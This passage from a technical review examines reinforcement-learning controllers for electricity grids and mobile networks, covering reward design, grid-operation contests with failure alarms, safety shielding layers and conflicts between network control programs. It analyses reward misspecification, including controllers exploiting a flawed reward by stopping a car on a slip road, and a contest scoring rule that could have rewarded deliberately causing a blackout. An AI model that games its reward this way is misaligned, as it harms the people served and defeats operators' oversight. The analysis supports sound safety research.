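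The loss term may also push the controller to run the network near the top of its permitted voltage band, where a smaller sudden rise would break the limit. Delivering the same power at a higher voltage takes less current, so line losses are roughly inversely proportional to the square of the voltage. Raising every voltage by about 1.9 per cent would cut these losses by around 3.6 per cent, close to the average reduction that Diao and colleagues report. They do not report where in the band the voltages ended up, and the reward did not count the remaining margin.

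Designers also have to choose a reward the controller can learn from, which may not be the most direct statement of the goal. Zhou and colleagues wanted their controller to correct each case in as few steps as possible, so they tried a reward of −1 for every step. This expressed the goal exactly, but training failed. When they added a bonus of 1,000 for reaching a safe state, training succeeded after about 900 training steps.

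### The New England tests

ISO New England, which operates the grid in six American states, took part in a more searching set of tests. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, include staff of the operator and academics at New Mexico State University. Despite the title, every test was a simulation. The team used three grid models:

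| Model | Size | Main questions |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test case | 14 buses, or connection points | Errors in the grid model |
| Illinois 200-bus system, an artificial grid | 200 buses | Errors in the grid model, line outages, number of devices moved |
| ISO New England's own model | About 21,000 buses, simplified to about 1,200 | Line outages, including unseen ones |

A grid company never knows the exact electrical properties of all its lines. To imitate this, the team trained controllers on models with errors in impedance, a line's opposition to alternating current, and tested them on the correct model. Some models had an error of 8 or 20 per cent on a single line, and others had random errors of up to 20 per cent in either direction on every line. The controllers still corrected the voltages, usually in one step. When the test also rewarded low losses, the errors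 made the controllers somewhat worse at reducing losses.

This is useful evidence that voltage control tolerates one kind of distribution shift. However, the team ran the impedance test only on the two smaller models, and the "real" grid was another simulation with the same equations. The test did not include faulty sensors, delayed commands or equipment that fails to respond.

Line outages change the network more abruptly. On the New England model, the team trained a controller with 20 selected outages, each removing one or two components, and then tested it on 10 new ones. It corrected every voltage violation in a single step across 5,000 scenarios, which varied demand and generation but included only those 10 outages. If the 10 had been a random sample, a perfect score would still be compatible with failure on about a quarter of all outages. The team chose them for variety and difficulty,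 so the result is more encouraging than that calculation suggests, though there is no exact figure to use instead.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the controllers can cope with inaccurate models, "thereby proving their suitability for real-world power grid management". The tests support a narrower conclusion, that the controllers merit a trial in which operators see their proposals. The paper lists closing the gap between simulation and operation as future work.

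### Moving one tap changer or all seventeen

The most instructive result concerns something the controllers did while succeeding. At each step, Shi and colleagues' reward is

- R₊ + F, if every voltage is between 0.95 and 1.05;
- −R₋ + F, if some voltage is outside that band but all are between 0.8 and 1.2;
- a large penalty otherwise.

R₊ and R₋ are fixed positive numbers, and F is an optional term for other goals. The score for a whole case is the average over its steps, so a quick correction scores higher than a slow one.

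In one experiment, each controller operated 17 tap changers on the 200-bus model. With F set to zero, the first of three controllers moved all 17 in 2,605 of 10,000 test cases and 16 in another 7,223. The other two moved all 17 in 2,174 and 490 cases, and none of the three moved fewer than 11 in any case.

The arithmetic explains why. Let R₊ be 100, an invented value, and suppose that moving one tap changer would correct the voltage. Moving all 17 in a way that also corrects it produces the same reward:

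one moved: 100 + 0 = 100  
seventeen moved: 100 + 0 = 100

The controller chooses a position for every tap changer at each step. A tap changer stays still only if the chosen position happens to match its current one, and the reward does not favour a match. An engineer would leave the other 16 alone without being told, because she knows moving them wears them out.

Shi and colleagues then set F = εN, where N is the number of tap changers left unmoved and ε is the bonus for each. With ε = 2, the two actions no longer tie:

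one moved: 100 + 2 × 16 = 132  
seventeen moved: 100 + 2 × 0 = 100

The controllers' behaviour changed accordingly. These averages follow from the published counts:

| Average number of tap changers moved | No bonus | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller 1 | 16.2 | 10.6 | incomplete |
| Controller 2 | 16.0 | 12.1 | 11.0 |
| Controller 3 | 15.2 | 14.4 | 10.2 |

The bonus worked better for some controllers than for others. With ε = 2, controller 1 spared more than a third of the devices, while controller 3 hardly changed. The averages also do not show how many moves were necessary, so even ten may be more than needed.

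A larger bonus would save more wear, up to a point. The formula pays F even while a voltage is outside its band, so a controller that does nothing collects the bonus for all 17 devices. Let R₋ be 50 and take a difficult case that really does require all 17 to move. Correcting it earns 100. Doing nothing earns −50 + 17ε, which is −16 when ε is 2 but 120 when ε is 10. Beyond about 8.8, the controller earns more by leaving the customers with a bad voltage. In general, inaction wins when

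ε × (moves needed) > R₊ + R₋.

As the bonus grows, the first cases the controller stops correcting are therefore those that need the most moves, which are likely to include the most serious disturbances. Averaging the reward over several steps does not help, because doing nothing gives the same average reward over several steps as over one.

It is unclear whether the published tests came near this point, because Shi and colleagues do not report R₊ and R₋ for this experiment, or the share of cases that ended with safe voltages at each size of bonus. For controller 1 with ε = 3, the counts add up to only 6,133 of the 10,000 cases. The other 3,867 may have taken fewer than five moves, for which the table has no column, but readers cannot tell whether the controller solved those cases efficiently or neglected them.

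A simple fix is to give the bonus only when every voltage is safe. Doing nothing about a violation then earns −50 however large ε is, and any one-step correction earns at least 100. A move of one tap position would still count the same as a move of ten. The count would also exclude wear that builds up over a day, because each test case is independent.

### Line overloads in East China

Adding a missing penalty to the reward does not guarantee that a controller will avoid the penalised outcome. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) studies the East China grid, where the sudden loss of a long-distance line can leave too little generation to meet demand. The grid's frequency then falls until other power stations make up the shortage. The five provincial systems supply the extra power in fixed proportions, which can overload the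 lines between them.

The team trained five controllers to adjust generators so that the frequency recovered without overloading 49 important connections. The controllers differed only in the random numbers used in training. Overloads reduced the reward and also counted towards a separate constraint. On 20,000 simulated cases, based on operating data from 2021, all five corrected every frequency problem. Two also removed every overload, while the other three left overloads in 68, 86 and 16 cases. The comparison method, which divided the adjustment among generators in proportion to their reserves, left at least one overload in every case.

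The controllers were a large improvement, but the paper's results contradict the "guaranteed satisfaction of system operational constraints" claimed in its conclusion. The constraint limits the expected number of overloads, an average over many situations, so a controller can satisfy it despite a few bad cases. On a real grid, even one overloaded line can disconnect and start a cascade. Zhou and colleagues sensibly recommend training several controllers, choosing the best and validating its decisions before execution. A decision took less than 20 milliseconds, which should leave time for a safety layer to calculate the resulting flows and reject any decision that would cause an overload.

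The printed reward also has a gap, because it penalizes a remaining power shortage only when some line is overloaded. With no overload, it includes only generation cost or transmission losses. Every controller still restored the frequency, so the simulator or some other part of the software probably kept generation and demand in balance. An engineer who reused the formula without that protection might get a controller that saves money by generating too little.

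### Costs left out and rewards exploited

*Expectation Alignment* (2024) identifies users' mistaken beliefs about the controller as one cause of reward misspecification. The tap-changer reward may be an example, because its designers could easily have expected a controller to leave idle equipment alone. The extra moves did not raise the reward, however, so this case differs from those in which training pushes the controller towards unwanted behaviour because that behaviour is rewarded.

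Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied such exploitation in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and a video game. They wrote nine flawed rewards and varied the controllers' ability, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks. Under five of the rewards, more capable controllers did worse at the true goal. In four of those five, the decline came with a sudden change in behaviour.

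In one traffic simulation, a learned controller drove a car that had to join a busy motorway. The goal was a short average journey time, but the reward measured average speed. Controllers with small neural networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly, while those with larger networks stopped on the slip road. An example with invented numbers shows how stopping can earn a higher reward. If 21 cars all travel at 25 metres a second after the merge, the average speed is 25. If one car stays stopped and never completes its journey while the other 20 travel at 28, the average is 26.7.

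This difference affects the remedy. Any positive bonus breaks a tie between moving one tap changer and moving 17, although a very small one may be hard to learn from. A penalty for stopping the car has to exceed the 1.7 points the controller gains by stopping. More training or a larger neural network is also more likely to make exploitation worse, because it helps the controller find loopholes that raise its reward.

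Changing a reward can encourage a controller to cause harm that the reward leaves out. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues used F to reward lower transmission losses. If they had used that term with the 17 tap changers, and each extra move had saved even a little electricity, moving all 17 would have earned more reward than moving one. The controller would then have been rewarded for moves that caused wear, which the formula still left out. Something similar happened in the epidemic simulation by Pan and colleagues, whose reward left out the political consequences of restrictions. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which improved the health and economic scores but would have been unpopular while few people were visibly ill.

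Checking that the reward usually rises with the true goal does not rule this out. Pan and colleagues found exploitation even where the two were strongly correlated. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), which analyses AI trained on human preferences, gives a formula that helps to explain why:

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is true quality, s is an irrelevant feature that the reward also counts, and α is the weight on quality. Let α be 0.7. An action with q = 0.9 and s = 0.2 earns 0.69, while a worse one with q = 0.6 and s = 1.0 earns 0.72. A controller that searches widely enough to find the second action will choose it, although most of the reward still depends on quality.

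Pan and colleagues also tested automatic detectors that compare a new controller's actions with those of a trusted one. Each detector performed little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. Comparing actions this way would probably have exposed the tap-changer problem, because an operator's usual corrections would have moved far fewer devices. It is less useful when a good controller is supposed to behave differently from the old one.

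Grid companies can also help before training begins, by stating their unwritten rules. *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of simulated grid tasks, includes control rules and safety constraints based on operators' expertise. Its contributors include staff of the grid operators National Grid ESO (Britain), RTE (France) and 50Hertz (Germany). *RL2Grid* reports that existing RL methods still struggle with the hard physical limits of real grids.

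## The Learning to Run a Power Network contests: grid agents that warn the operator

An operator cannot study every proposal from a controller equally closely, so it would help if the controller could warn her when to doubt it. The French grid company RTE and its partners tested this idea in 2021, in one of the Learning to Run a Power Network contests held between 2019 and 2023. Entrants submitted a program, called an agent, that ran a simulated grid by itself. Some agents were learned controllers, some followed hand-written rules, and many combined the two. RTE's longer-term aim is an assistant for operators. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) argue that control rooms now face more information and uncertainty than supervision alone can handle. All results from the contests, and from later studies that use the same software, come from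 simulation.

### Rerouting power before a line disconnects

A line that carries too much power overheats and can sag dangerously close to the ground, so it has to be switched off before it does damage. Its power then moves to other lines. In an invented example, a power station sends 300 megawatts to a city over two lines, each with a limit of 180. The lines' electrical properties determine how the power divides, and in this case 200 megawatts take the northern line and 100 the southern one. If the overloaded northern line disconnects, the southern line has to carry all 300 and soon disconnects too, a cascade that leaves the city without power.

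An agent can prevent it by changing generation, for example by having a power station on the city's side produce more, but the grid company then has to compensate the power stations. The other method, switching, is nearly free. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) explain how it works in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*. Lines meet at substations, and each substation in the contests has two metal bars, called busbars, that lines can connect to. When every line uses the same busbar, the substation acts as a single junction. Moving some lines to the other busbar splits it into two junctions, which changes how much power each line carries. In the example, a split might change the flows to 160 and 140 megawatts, within both limits.

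The difficulty is the number of options. A substation with n connections can be rearranged in

2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1

ways, because each connection can go to either busbar, swapping the two busbars changes nothing, and one arrangement is already in use. Seven connections give 63 options and 17 give 65,535. The 2021 contest used a grid of 36 substations with more than 70,000 possible switching actions. *RL2Grid*, the set of simulated tasks that grid companies helped to design, includes a version of this grid in which a single substation accounts for most of the options.

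A run lasted one week, in steps of five minutes. An agent could rearrange only one substation per step and then had to leave the same equipment alone for about 15 minutes. A line disconnected automatically after roughly 15 minutes of overload, and the agent might have to wait hours before reconnecting it. Agents had access to the complete state of the grid and could simulate an action before taking it, but they had no information about future demand or which line would fail next. The simulator handled voltage and the balance between supply and demand. A run ended as soon as any substation stopped supplying its customers. This is stricter than in reality, where the operator can keep running the rest of the grid after a local power cut.

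### Alarms and the attention budget

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2021 contest, which attracted 100 participants. Each agent ran the grid through 24 separate weeks. About once a day, an "opponent" program disconnected one of ten lines for two to eight hours. Running the grid well counted for 70 per cent of the final score, and alarms counted for the other 30 per cent. An agent could raise an alarm when it predicted that it would fail, and each alarm named one of three areas of the grid as the source of the trouble.

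An agent that raised alarms constantly would be useless, so the organisers represented the operator's attention as a budget with a maximum of 3. Each alarm subtracts 1, and a day without alarms restores 1.5. An agent that has used up its budget has to wait 16 hours before it can raise another alarm.

An alarm is valid only if it comes between 60 and 10 minutes before the failure. Any later and an operator would have no time to study the problem, while an earlier alarm is too vague to help. The ideal is 35 minutes. The alarm score for each week is

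- 100, if the grid does not fail;
- 100 × (1 − |35 − m|/25) × F, if it fails m minutes after a valid alarm;
- −200, if it fails without a valid alarm.

F is 1 if the agent named the right area and 0.67 otherwise. A warning 50 minutes before the failure is 15 minutes from the ideal, so it scores 100 × (1 − 15/25) = 40 points, or about 27 with the wrong area. An unwarned blackout loses the agent 200 points, so even a poor warning scores far better than none.

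The published results do not quite follow this formula. An alarm 40 minutes before a failure should earn 80 points, or 54 with the wrong area, but the results table gives 64. All nine valid alarms in the table fit a version in which the fraction is squared and F is two-thirds for a wrong area. Under that version, the warning at 50 minutes would earn 64 points, or 43 with the wrong area.

### How the entries did

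The two best agents, from the teams xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures and the runner-up before four. Both did much better than chance. An agent that raised an alarm whenever its budget allowed would cover one 50-minute window every 16 hours, so it would catch only about one failure in 20 if failures came at random.

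The winner looked up to four steps ahead and raised an alarm only when it could find no sequence of actions to relieve an overload. The runner-up reacted to overloads more readily and used a trained model to estimate whether an alarm was appropriate. The runner-up had less than one alarm left 10 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for the winner.

The winner warned too late of three failures. In each case, it raised its last alarm only ten minutes before the grid failed. Such failures often came right after the opponent disconnected a high-voltage line. To warn of them in time, an agent would have to recognise, before the line was lost, that the grid could not survive without it.

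The successful alarms were also less precise than they appear from the totals. Marot and colleagues found two weeks in which both agents' last alarms were well timed partly because the agents then ran out of budget. With more budget, they would probably have sent more alarms. If the organisers used the squared formula, eight of the nine valid alarms named the wrong area, so an operator who trusted them would usually have looked in the wrong place first. Guessing among three areas would be right about a third of the time, so there is no sign that the agents could predict where the failure would start.

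The contest did not count false alarms. The winner raised roughly 80 alarms over about 130 simulated days (0.63 a day) and gave valid warning of five failures. Some of the other alarms may have concerned real dangers that the agent then averted, but the published figures do not separate these from false alarms. An operator would want that breakdown to decide how seriously to take an alarm.

Marot and colleagues concluded that the agents were not yet trustworthy enough, then tested a simple alarm rule with two other agents in 24 month-long runs. The rule raised an alarm when one line was disconnected and another was overloaded. A second version also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent might attack.

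| Agent | Valid alarms, simple rule | Valid alarms, with simulated line losses |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 14 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Searches for corrective actions | 10 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

Neither agent completed a single month, but the failures of the better one were harder to predict. An agent that does nothing fails for obvious reasons, whereas the better agent corrects the obvious problems and fails only in more complicated ways. The rule also wastes its limited alarms on overloads that the better agent is about to fix. Improving a controller can therefore make it harder to supervise through alarms.

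### What the score says about trust

No human operator took part in the contest, and an alarm had no effect on the simulated grid, so the agent carried on and the blackout happened anyway. A good alarm score therefore shows that an agent can predict some of its own failures, but not that an operator with 35 minutes' notice could have prevented them. The organisers chose 35 minutes as the time a person would need for a proper study, and say that later contests might adjust it.

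Taking over could be difficult even with a good warning. In one week, the runner-up raised its last alarm more than an hour before the failure, ran out of budget and then made many switching moves that took the grid far from its usual arrangement. An operator taking over at that point would have had to understand an unfamiliar grid before repairing it. Only experiments on human takeover can show how often operators would succeed.

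The budget is also a crude model of attention. Marot and colleagues argue that a relevant warning should strengthen the relationship between operator and agent and a useless one should weaken it, but the contest deducts 1 from the budget for either. An empty budget refills after two days without alarms, even if false alarms emptied it. A real operator might remember the false alarms for longer, and might be too busy one afternoon to deal with a warning even if the agent had been silent all week.

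An agent that never fails gets a perfect alarm score even if it raises no alarms. This rule is sensible in a contest, because preventing a blackout is better than predicting one. But a grid company could not use that score to judge how the agent would behave when it met a problem it could not solve.

The scoring could reward an agent for causing a blackout. Suppose an agent has raised an alarm, cannot raise another, and expects the grid to fail in two hours. If it waits, the alarm will have come too early and the agent will lose 200 points. If it lets the grid fail 35 minutes after the alarm, it can earn 100 points. Marot and colleagues checked for this reward misspecification and found no sign that the agents had failed deliberately in order to improve their alarm scores.

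### A safety layer that simulates each action

An alarm is no help against an action that overloads a line within minutes, but a safety layer can be. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, describes one that works on the contests' simulated grids. At each step:

1. The learned controller reads the state of the grid and proposes an action, such as disconnecting a line.
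2. The safety layer applies the action to a simulated copy of the grid and calculates the flows one step later.
3. It divides the flow on each line by that line's limit. A result above 1 means an overload.
4. If the highest result is within the threshold, the action goes ahead.
5. If not, the layer vetoes the action, replaces it and records the veto.

Suppose the busiest line is at 0.93 of its thermal limit and the controller proposes an action that would raise it to 1.06. The layer vetoes the action. If doing nothing would put the line at 0.95, the layer makes no change to the grid.

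In the main text, Malik gives a threshold of 1.0 and says the layer looks for the safe action closest to the one proposed, but in the appendix the threshold is 0.98 and the replacement is always to do nothing. If a line failure pushes another line to 1.05, doing nothing leaves that line overloaded, whereas a search might find a way to relieve it. Neither version can keep the grid within its limits when no safe action exists.

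The stress tests used a small grid of 14 substations and forced a line out of service. Each run could last up to 200 steps:

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line load | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned controller with safety layer | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with safety layer | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The layer tripled the survival time, but lines still exceeded their limits by 14 per cent on average at the peak. The layer therefore did not guarantee safe operation, although the paper says it does. The two-level controller, in which a learned program chooses a general goal and a lower level carries it out, did much better. It needed only one veto in every four runs, so most of its advantage probably came from better proposals. Malik does not report a stress test of this controller without the safety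 layer, which would have settled the question.

The tests on a larger grid provide little evidence about safety, because all four versions of the controller survived all 200 steps, including the simplest one, which had no safety layer. The simplest version's average peak load was 0.88, against 0.87 for the complete system. Two hundred steps also cover less than 17 hours, while the contests ran for a week.

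Malik acknowledges that the layer looks only one step ahead and needs a fast, reliable model of the grid. It would allow an action that is harmless for the next five minutes even if that action left too little spare capacity for the evening peak. Looking further ahead would help, but it would also require accurate forecasts of demand and wind.

### Learned switching against simple rules

Learned agents won most of the contests, but hand-written ones were often close behind. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) review the second contest of 2020 in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*. In one half of that contest, the runner-up was a program that simulated a fixed list of 200 switching actions and picked a suitable one. It scored 49.3 points against the winner's 51.1, on a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and completing every week scores 80. The top ten agents in both halves all simulated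 actions before taking them. In 2022, according to van der Sar and colleagues, agents that used no learning took second and third place.

The simplest rule is to leave the grid alone when nothing is wrong. *RL2Grid* measured how much this helps by training controllers with PPO, a standard RL method, and recording how much of a simulated month they kept the grid running. The "idle" rule takes no action while every line is below 95 per cent of its limit. The "recovery" rule uses these periods to return substations to their normal arrangement, as operators do.

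| Grid | PPO alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, with sudden line failures | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations, planned maintenance only | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations, with sudden line failures and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% |

The rules helped on every grid, but on the three larger ones even the best of these controllers failed within about eight days on average. The controllers used standard methods, trained for 48 hours and could choose from only 50 switching actions, so a specialist team could do better. Still, the results show that success on the smallest grid is a poor guide to performance on larger ones, and real transmission grids can have thousands of connection points.

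The results were worse when *RL2Grid* added operators' constraints to the training. One constraint forbade any loss of supply or splitting of the grid into isolated parts, and the other limited line overloads. The method turns each constraint into a penalty and raises the penalty while the controller keeps breaking the limit. Even on the smallest grid, the constrained controllers failed to run the grid effectively and caused more severe overloads than the unconstrained ones. *RL2Grid* suggests that the constraints may have made it too hard for the controller to learn anything useful.

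Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *MARL2GRID-TR*, which divides each grid among several controllers, much as grid companies divide theirs into zones. On the 14-substation grid, the best unconstrained group of controllers kept the grid running for 79 per cent of the test period, compared with 18 per cent for doing nothing. This fell to 19 per cent with the constraint on lost supply and to 4 per cent, worse than doing nothing, with the constraint on overloads.

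The idle rule also failed in this setting. It had raised PPO's survival from 74 to 99 per cent in *RL2Grid*, but it cut the controller group's survival to about 20 per cent. Marchesini and colleagues explain that the rule gave the controllers too few chances to practise actions that required coordination.

Learned controllers did better at adjusting generation. On the 118-substation grid, a single learned controller survived 67 per cent of the test period, compared with 34 per cent for a rule that reconnected lines whenever possible and 29 per cent for doing nothing. Adjusting generation is easier to learn because the controller sets a few dozen quantities instead of choosing among tens of thousands of arrangements.

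Two other studies from 2026 compare learning with search. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control in Power Grids*, trained one neural network to predict which switching actions would leave the lowest peak load, and a second to choose among the best candidates. On the 36-substation grid, their controller earned 95 per cent of the reward of an exhaustive search that simulated the candidate actions one step ahead. The controller took under a thousandth of a second per step, compared with 0.18 seconds for the search. Both are fast enough for this grid, where an agent has five minutes for each step, but simulating a full-sized grid takes longer.

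Their hardest test used 118 substations and an opponent that could disconnect up to three lines at once. An adapted version of the 2023 contest winner lasted longest, an average of 718 of the 2,017 steps, or about two and a half days of the week. The new controller lasted 435 steps and plain PPO 113. The adapted winner used only switching, although the original could also change generation. The 2023 contest had set a broader task, which included limiting the carbon emissions caused by corrective actions, according to the *White paper L2RPN 2023* (2024) by Artelys, the runner-up.

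Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, used tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of actions and follows the most promising ones further. On the 14-substation grid, their best agent survived 98.4 per cent of a four-week run, compared with 10.5 per cent for an agent that did nothing. The simplest reward, which gave 1 for each step that the grid kept running and 0 for a failure, worked best. With a reward that combined several goals, survival was only about 56 per cent.

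A version of the search with no learned guidance still survived about 90 per cent of the run. Zetto and colleagues suggest that good grid control may depend more on search and physics-based rules than on what the controller has learned. If so, supervision would be easier, because a search produces a list of the alternatives it simulated and the line loads it predicted for each, which an operator can check.

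### Hostile disconnections and false readings

Agents coped with many hostile disconnections but not with the worst ones. In the half of the 2020 contest that included an opponent, every leading agent failed to complete the same nine of the 24 test weeks. Nearly all of these weeks were in winter, when demand was high and the lines had little spare capacity. Marot and colleagues report that agents trained against an opponent became more robust and eventually performed better overall.

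The other half of that contest tested distribution shift by changing the share of renewable energy. At least one agent completed each week with a share of 17 or 22 per cent, but there were seven weeks with a share of 27 or 32 per cent that no agent completed. Only the 32 per cent share was outside the range in the training data, so unfamiliar conditions do not explain all the failures.

Grid companies apply a stricter standard than either test. The grid must survive the loss of any single component at any time, whereas an opponent that attacks about once a day tests only a few of these losses. *RL2Grid* recommends that future tests check every such loss, or use opponents designed to exploit a particular agent's weaknesses. It proposes that learned controllers then run in shadow mode and behind safety filters before any wider use.

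The contests gave every agent complete and accurate readings, which a real control room cannot count on. A search found no published test of the contest agents with corrupted measurements. An agent that received a false line load would also use it in its simulations, so the check on each action would rely on the same false value.

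## Mobile networks: controllers that work against each other

Each agent in the grid contests was the only controller of its grid, but a mobile network often has several control programs working on the same radio equipment. One program can undo another's changes even when both work as designed. The measurements of these conflicts come from laboratories and mostly involve programs that follow hand-written rules. Learned controllers do run in live mobile networks, but most of the evidence about them comes from the companies that sell or use them.

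### What the programs control

A mobile network divides an area into cells, and a radio on a mast or rooftop serves the phones in each one. Control programs can change several things about a cell:

- Transmit power: more power reaches phones further away but interferes more with neighbouring cells.
- Antenna tilt: pointing the antenna further down strengthens the signal near the mast and weakens it at the edge of the cell.
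- Handover thresholds: these determine how much better a neighbouring cell's signal must be before a phone moves to it.
- Sleep: a cell with few users can switch off its radio to save electricity while its neighbours take over.
- Resource blocks: these are the small portions of radio spectrum that a cell shares out among its users.

Network companies have usually bought their radios and control software from the same supplier. Open RAN (open radio access network) is a set of standards that lets them mix suppliers. The O-RAN Alliance, a consortium of network companies, manufacturers and academics, writes the standards. They provide for two kinds of control program: xApps, which act within 10 milliseconds to a second, and rApps, which act more slowly. Because xApps act so quickly, people can only decide beforehand which ones may run and what they may change.

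A network company might buy an energy-saving program from one supplier and a load-balancing program from another. *QACM* (2024) points out that such programs typically do not share information. Replacing them all with one program would avoid the problem, but Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (*PACIFISTA*, 2024) consider this unworkable because there are far too many possible actions and network states to search in real time.

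### Three kinds of conflict

The Open RAN literature distinguishes three kinds of conflict:

- In a direct conflict, two programs set the same parameter. One gives video users 30 resource blocks and the other gives them 10.
- In an indirect conflict, two programs set different parameters that affect the same measurement. One lowers a cell's power while the other changes its tilt, and both affect the signal at the cell's edge.
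- In an implicit conflict, programs with different goals interfere in a way that nobody foresaw and that appears only in operation.

Software with access to every command can catch a direct conflict before the commands reach the network. According to *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (2024), finding an indirect conflict requires measurements after the programs have acted, and finding an implicit one often requires watching the network over time.

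*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) criticises the official definitions for lacking clear examples and describes the difference between indirect and implicit conflicts as hard to understand. Brach del Prever and colleagues separate the two by whether anyone can observe the dependence between the parameters. By that distinction, an implicit conflict becomes an indirect one once engineers work out its cause.

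### An energy saver against a load balancer

In an invented example, cells A and B cover the same town square, each can carry 100 phones, and 80 phones are in use. Every ten minutes, the energy saver puts B to sleep if the two cells together have fewer than 90 phones, because A could carry them all. Five minutes later, the load balancer checks whether either cell has more than 70 phones. If so, it changes the handover thresholds to move half of that cell's phones to the other cell, which wakes up if it was asleep.

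| Time | Action | Phones on A | Phones on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:59 | None | 40 | 40 |
| 14:00 | Energy saver puts B to sleep | 80 | 0 |
| 14:05 | Load balancer moves half the phones to B | 40 | 40 |
| 14:10 | Energy saver puts B to sleep | 80 | 0 |
| 14:15 | Load balancer moves half the phones to B | 40 | 40 |

This conflict is indirect because the energy saver controls sleep and the load balancer controls handovers, but both change the load on A. The cycle moves 40 phones at once 12 times an hour, which makes 480 handovers. If one handover in a hundred fails, about five phones lose their connection every hour. B sleeps only half the time, so the energy saver saves half the energy it would if B stayed asleep. A is over the load balancer's limit for the half of each cycle when B is asleep.

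The oscillation occurs only when there are more than 70 but fewer than 90 phones. With 95, B stays awake. With 60, A carries them all without exceeding 70 and B stays asleep, so a test on a quiet night would not reveal the problem. Lowering the energy saver's threshold from 90 to 70 would stop the oscillation, but an engineer would need to know both suppliers' thresholds to see that.

### A conflict measured in an emulator

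Brach del Prever and colleagues measured a direct conflict between two programs on Colosseum, an emulator in which real radios exchange signals over cables while a computer simulates outdoor conditions. They recreated part of Rome with one base station, six user devices and 50 resource blocks. One program was designed to maximise throughput, the rate at which data reach users, and the other to save energy by using as few blocks as possible.

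When each program ran alone, the throughput program delivered a median of about 4 megabits a second to the high-speed users, and the energy saver gave them only about 5 blocks. When both ran together, the allocation oscillated. Throughput was about half what the throughput program achieved alone, yet the network used more blocks than under the energy saver alone, so neither program met its goal.

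The size of the loss is uncertain. The paper's detailed results show a 32 per cent reduction for what appears to be the same pair of programs, and 16 per cent for two programs with similar allocations. The programs were also not learned controllers. Each drew a new random allocation around a fixed average every quarter of a second, so it could not respond to the other program or to the network.

The team also profiled three learned controllers that shared a goal but controlled different settings. On a scale from 0 (identical results) to 1 (no overlap), throughput differed by 0.14 between one pair and by 0.46 between another. The largest difference between scripted programs was 0.82. These results suggest that shared goals reduce conflict, but they provide little evidence about learned controllers with opposing goals.

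PACIFISTA, the team's tool, profiles programs before installation and rejects combinations whose conflict score exceeds a tolerance set by the network company. One scripted program could run alongside only one of the other four at a tolerance of 0.25, and alongside three at 0.5. A strict setting therefore prevents the company from using functions it might have used safely, because the score does not directly measure harm. In *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026), another pair of programs, one for saving energy and one for throughput, chose very different allocations on Colosseum, but their throughput differed by only 0.34 because the radio conditions and the amount of traffic reduced the effect.

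### Fixed priority tested with real phones

Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, tested a remedy over the air at Virginia Tech, with one base station and three Samsung phones. Earlier studies had used simulation or emulated radio channels. The team divided the cell's capacity into two slices, A for priority users and B for everyone else. Two rule-based programs set the size of the slices every ten seconds. An even-split program always gave each slice half, while a priority program gave slice A the share

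(r + 1/S)/2,

where r is the fraction of phones in slice A and S is the number of slices. With one phone in each slice, this is (1/2 + 1/2)/2 = 1/2, so the programs agree. When a third phone joins slice A, the share becomes (2/3 + 1/2)/2 = 7/12, or about 58 per cent, and the conflict begins.

In ten runs, the network carried out both programs' commands. In another ten, software intercepted the commands and rejected the even-split program's commands whenever the two programs disagreed.

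| | Average throughput per phone | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 14.2 Mbit/s | 2.96 Mbit/s |
| Fixed priority | 15.1 Mbit/s | 0.65 Mbit/s |

Fixed priority reduced the variability by 78 per cent, and the least steady run with it was steadier than the steadiest run without it. Average throughput rose slightly, but the runs differed so much that this could easily be chance. In one unmitigated run, a phone's throughput swung between about 10 and 24 megabits a second, although the programs' allocations differed by only a twelfth of the capacity. Constant switching between the two allocations probably did more damage than either would have done alone.

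The result is convincing for this conflict. However, the remedy amounts to ignoring the even-split program whenever it matters, so uninstalling that program would probably have worked just as well. A harder test would use two programs that are each sometimes right.

### What the other remedies cost

Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026) compare a wider range of remedies in *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management*. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document without the status of a standard, written by staff of Huawei, the University of Oulu and the test-equipment company Viavi. They also cover goals that contradict each other as written, but consider conflicts that emerge only in the running network the most difficult. Their example is an antenna tilt that improves coverage until a power-saving feature cancels the improvement.

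| Remedy | Where it works best | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | A few programs with visible conflicts | The lower-ranked goal loses every time |
| Single arbiter | Goals that allow a compromise | Someone must predict the effects and weigh the goals |
| Negotiation or prices | Many programs competing for a resource | Suppliers need a common protocol, and programs may manipulate it |
| Joint training | Conflicts nobody can describe in advance | Suppliers must train together, with weak guarantees |

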